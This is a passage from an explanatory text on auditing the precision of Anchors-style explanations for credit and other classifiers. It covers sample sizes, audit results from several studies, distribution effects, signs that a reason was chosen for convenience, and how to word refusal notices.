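Estimating the precision itself takes far more completions. For an estimate within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, the sampling formula given earlier, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, gives

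$$N = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400.$$

A lender who only needs to avoid overstating the precision can replace the 2 in the numerator with 1, which reduces N to about 15,000.

These figures are for a single reason. If a company tests 1,000 bad reasons at 95 percent confidence, up to 50 may pass. To be 95 percent sure that no bad reason passes in a batch of 20, the tester can divide the allowed 5 percent chance of error equally among them, which raises the completions needed for each reason from 59 to 117.

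*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that tests explanations in two stages to reduce the number of model calls. It first uses a small sample to reject explanations that clearly don't agree with the model often enough, then precisely estimates the rate of agreement only for the rest.

An outside auditor may have to rely on real decisions because the provider doesn't accept invented inputs. The auditor then needs more decisions when a reason covers fewer applicants, so short reasons are easier to audit as well as easier to read. To expect 59 matches, the auditor needs 236 decisions if the reason applies to a quarter of all applicants, but about 60,000 if it names ten binary features and the distribution is uniform. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who pool decisions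 and explanations and check them for consistency. These auditors can need a very large number of queries, especially with many features, and the number depends on how small a region each explanation covers.

### Audits of Anchors

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) checked the precision that Anchors reports. They trained small binarized neural networks on three datasets and ran Anchors with δ = 0.95 on 300 random inputs from each dataset. They translated each network and anchor into a logical formula whose solutions are the anchor's completions. They then used a program to estimate the number of solutions and the share that kept the label.

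Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three datasets. The table shows the gap between that figure and the estimated share, first for all completions and then for those that change at most half of the instance's features outside the anchor.

| Dataset | Average gap, all completions | Average gap, completions near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Repeat offending | 0.25 | 0.21 |
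| Lending Club (loans) | 0.13 | 0.08 |

On Adult, the average precision over all completions was therefore about 0.65. The counting program is approximate, but its error in earlier studies was typically about 4 percent, far too small to explain a gap of 0.34.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied a stricter test by checking whether an anchor had any exceptions at all. They trained boosted trees on five datasets, computed an anchor for every distinct instance, and used a solver to search for an input that matched the anchor but received a different label. When the solver found one, they repaired the anchor by starting from the full instance and deleting features one at a time, trying the anchor's own features last so that these tended to stay in the reason.

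| Dataset (features) | Anchors with an exception | Average anchor length | Minimal exact reason | Minimum exact reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (12) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending Club (9) | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Repeat offending (15) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS (11) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit (21) | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

The 99.7 percent for German credit shows that readers should expect an anchor to have exceptions. It is not a failure rate, because Anchors allows exceptions, and a single exception among millions of completions is compatible with a precision of 0.95. On Lending Club, removing every exception added only 0.1 features on average, so there was little reason to accept any. Checking an anchor took the solver between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average.

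In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) repeated the original Anchors experiments on three datasets with four models each. They collected the anchors for each validation set and looked for conflicts, which are pairs of anchors that give different labels but can both apply to the same input. Such an input is an exception to at least one of the two anchors. They found conflicts in all twelve cases, among 0.25 to 9.38 percent of the pairs with different labels, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected conflicts to be rare. For the neural network on Adult, 597 anchors produced 3,212 conflicting pairs. An auditor can run this check on old refusal and approval letters without access to the model.

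Exact reasons need checking too, because the software that computes them may have bugs. A 2025 paper reports bugs in PyXAI, a tool for computing such explanations, including one related to how the tool breaks ties. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, hosts related examples. Testing a reason on new completions can show that it isn't exact, since one exception is enough, but can't prove that it is.

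### How much of the gap comes from the reference distribution

The 2019 audits treat all combinations of features as possible, and the first audit gives them equal weight. Anchors normally samples from data, so some of the disagreement is about which cases matter. Izza and colleagues measured how much of it is in their 2022 study of decision trees. They ran Anchors at its default threshold of 0.95, once with the training data and once with uniform samples, then calculated the precision of both sets of anchors under the uniform distribution.

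| Dataset | Anchors from training data: precision, length | Anchors from uniform samples: precision, length |
|---|---|---|
| kr-vs-kp | 0.69, 7.9 | 0.97, 3.6 |
| adult | 0.77, 7.0 | 0.94, 10.0 |
| dermatology | 0.33, 4.8 | 0.87, 13.1 |
| soybean | 0.34, 8.6 | 0.75, 19.2 |
| letter | 0.71, 13.2 | 0.66, 13.7 |
| spambase | 0.63, 6.3 | 0.65, 28.0 |
| texture | 0.32, 16.5 | 0.32, 17.5 |

Averaged over the seven datasets, precision rose from 0.54 to 0.74, closing about half of the gap to 0.95. The distribution explains nearly all of the shortfall on the first two datasets, most of it on the next two, and almost none on the last three. Part of the rest may come from the out-of-distribution samples that the Anchors software can generate.

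A toy model from Ignatiev and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. It sorts animals into seven classes using one yes-or-no question per class, and it labels a pit viper as a reptile. The anchor has four conditions, including no milk and no fins. If the answers to the other five questions are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, the model predicts "reptile" for only 3 in 32 completions, because this assumption allows animals with six legs and a backbone, or with feathers and venom. Most of these animals don't exist, so 3/32 is little evidence of how accurate the anchor is for real animals. The dataset also contains a toad, which matches the anchor but gets the label "amphibian", and readers should be told about this exception.

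### Signs of an unreliable or convenient reason

Some problems are visible before anyone runs a test.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The stated precision is barely above δ | The search stopped on a lucky estimate | Test on new completions, or search again with a higher δ |
| The precision is exactly 1, but comes from samples | Few cases matched the reason | Ask how many |
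| The reason changes between runs | Sampling error, or several reasons that meet δ | Run the search ten times and compare |
| Other reasons are equally short | The provider could pick the most convenient one | Ask how the provider chose |
| δ or the distribution differs from the usual one | Someone changed it after seeing the result | Recompute with the usual settings |

None of these signs proves that anything is wrong. A method that looks for the shortest reason will often end just above δ, because any shorter reason would fall below it.

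Having several equally short reasons is a problem even if all of them are exact. The model's prediction for the pit viper has two exact reasons, each with six conditions. Both include no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins and no legs. One adds that the animal has a tail, and the other that it is venomous. A reader who sees only the first would not learn that venom matters to the model.

The thousand-feature model of Subercaseaux and colleagues gives a provider far more reasons to choose from. Feature 1 together with any 250 of the 999 small features is an exact reason, so there are more than 10²⁴² exact reasons of equal length. The provider can leave out any feature except the first, and as many as 749 at once, so a feature's absence from the reason doesn't mean the model ignores it. "Feature 1 and any 250 of the others" is shorter and more informative than any single reason. Where no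 such summary exists, the provider can commit to a tie-breaking rule in advance and say which features appear in every reason of the same length.

A provider can also hide a sensitive feature by changing the threshold. Suppose feature 3 in the five-feature model is sensitive. At δ = 0.9 with uniform completions, the shortest reason is {1, 3, 4}. If the provider lowers δ to 0.6, both {1, 3} and {1, 4} qualify, and it can show {1, 4}.

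A change to the distribution is harder to notice. The provider could keep δ at 0.9 but draw completions from a branch where only one applicant in ten has a 1 on feature 3. If the other features stay equally likely to be 0 or 1, {1, 4} has a precision of 0.925, and the software returns it as the shortest reason. That figure is correct for the branch, but the reason holds for only a quarter of the applicants who match {1, 4} and have a 1 on feature 3, so precision needs checking within groups.

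A more direct test is to change only the sensitive feature and see whether the label changes. Here, flipping feature 3 changes the label for three eighths of all possible inputs, regardless of which features the stated reason omits.

Even a well-meant choice of distribution can change which features an explanation names. Shrotri and colleagues explained a bank's marketing model with and without rules that exclude impossible clients, such as married students. Adding the rules replaced two of the five most important features.

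### Wording the result

A notice to a refused applicant could read as follows, with invented figures.

> The model refused your application. It refuses most applicants with income below $25,000 and debts above half their income. We tested this on 1,000 past applications with both features, and the model refused 970 and approved 30. One of the approved applicants owned a home and asked for a small loan. There may be other reasons for the refusal, and changing these two things does not guarantee approval. You can ask us for a longer reason with fewer exceptions.

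The count of 970 out of 1,000 supports a precision of at least 0.95 at 95 percent confidence, if the applications are a random sample that was not used in the search. A technical record should also include this bound, δ, the date of the data, and the precision of the empty reason.

The notice should include the number of cases because people tend to pay too little attention to it. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) concludes from psychological research on overconfidence that analysts will substantially overrate rules learned from data when the rules have high precision but rest on few cases. The research covered other kinds of judgement and did not test such rules, so a provider should still try the notice's wording on real readers. Writing "six of seven" instead of "86 percent" at least lets them see how little evidence there is.

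The same review suggests making exceptions to a rule easy to find, and there is also a theoretical argument for showing them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, under its definition, anchors with a precision below 1 are uninformative about a model that could be a decision tree of any depth, because the exceptions allow the model to behave in any way. Anchors become informative if their precision is 1 or if the tree's depth has a known limit. This is a worst-case result, and a reason with a precision of 0.97 still helps someone predict the label of a random completion. But a reader can't tell from the precision alone whether the exceptions are scattered or all come from one group.

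The most useful exception to show is usually one that differs little from the reader's own case. For the reason {1, 3} in the five-feature model, the only exception differs from the instance on feature 4 alone, so the reader can also see that adding feature 4 would make the reason exact. If the exception is a real person, the notice should leave out anything that could identify them.

### When a reason fails the check

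If many reasons fall slightly short on new completions, the provider can raise δ during the search and leave the published threshold unchanged, for example by searching at 0.97 and promising 0.95. The drawback is that the reasons get longer. In a comparison on 100 test instances, *ReasonX* (2026) found that raising the threshold made anchors longer and reduced their coverage. Raising the published threshold makes sense when exceptions do more harm than expected.

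If a single reason fails, the provider can often use the saved exceptions to repair it. When most of them share a feature value that the instance doesn't have, adding the instance's own value for that feature to the reason excludes those exceptions. The provider then has to test the longer reason on a new set of completions, because it used the first set to choose the feature. If the exceptions come mainly from one group, a separate reason for that group may be clearer than a longer one for everybody.

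Sometimes no reason within the length limit passes. The repaired reasons for German credit averaged nine features, and even the shortest exact reasons had more than six, so a limit of three would often rule out an exact reason. Anchors always returns a reason, however long, but *ReasonX* may return none if the decision tree it uses to imitate the model has too low a confidence for the instance. When no reason passes, the notice could read: "No reason with three or fewer features met our standard of 95 percent. The best one we found holds for 81 percent of similar cases, and the full list of nine is available on request." If the search did not try every combination, "we found no such reason" is more accurate than "no such reason exists".
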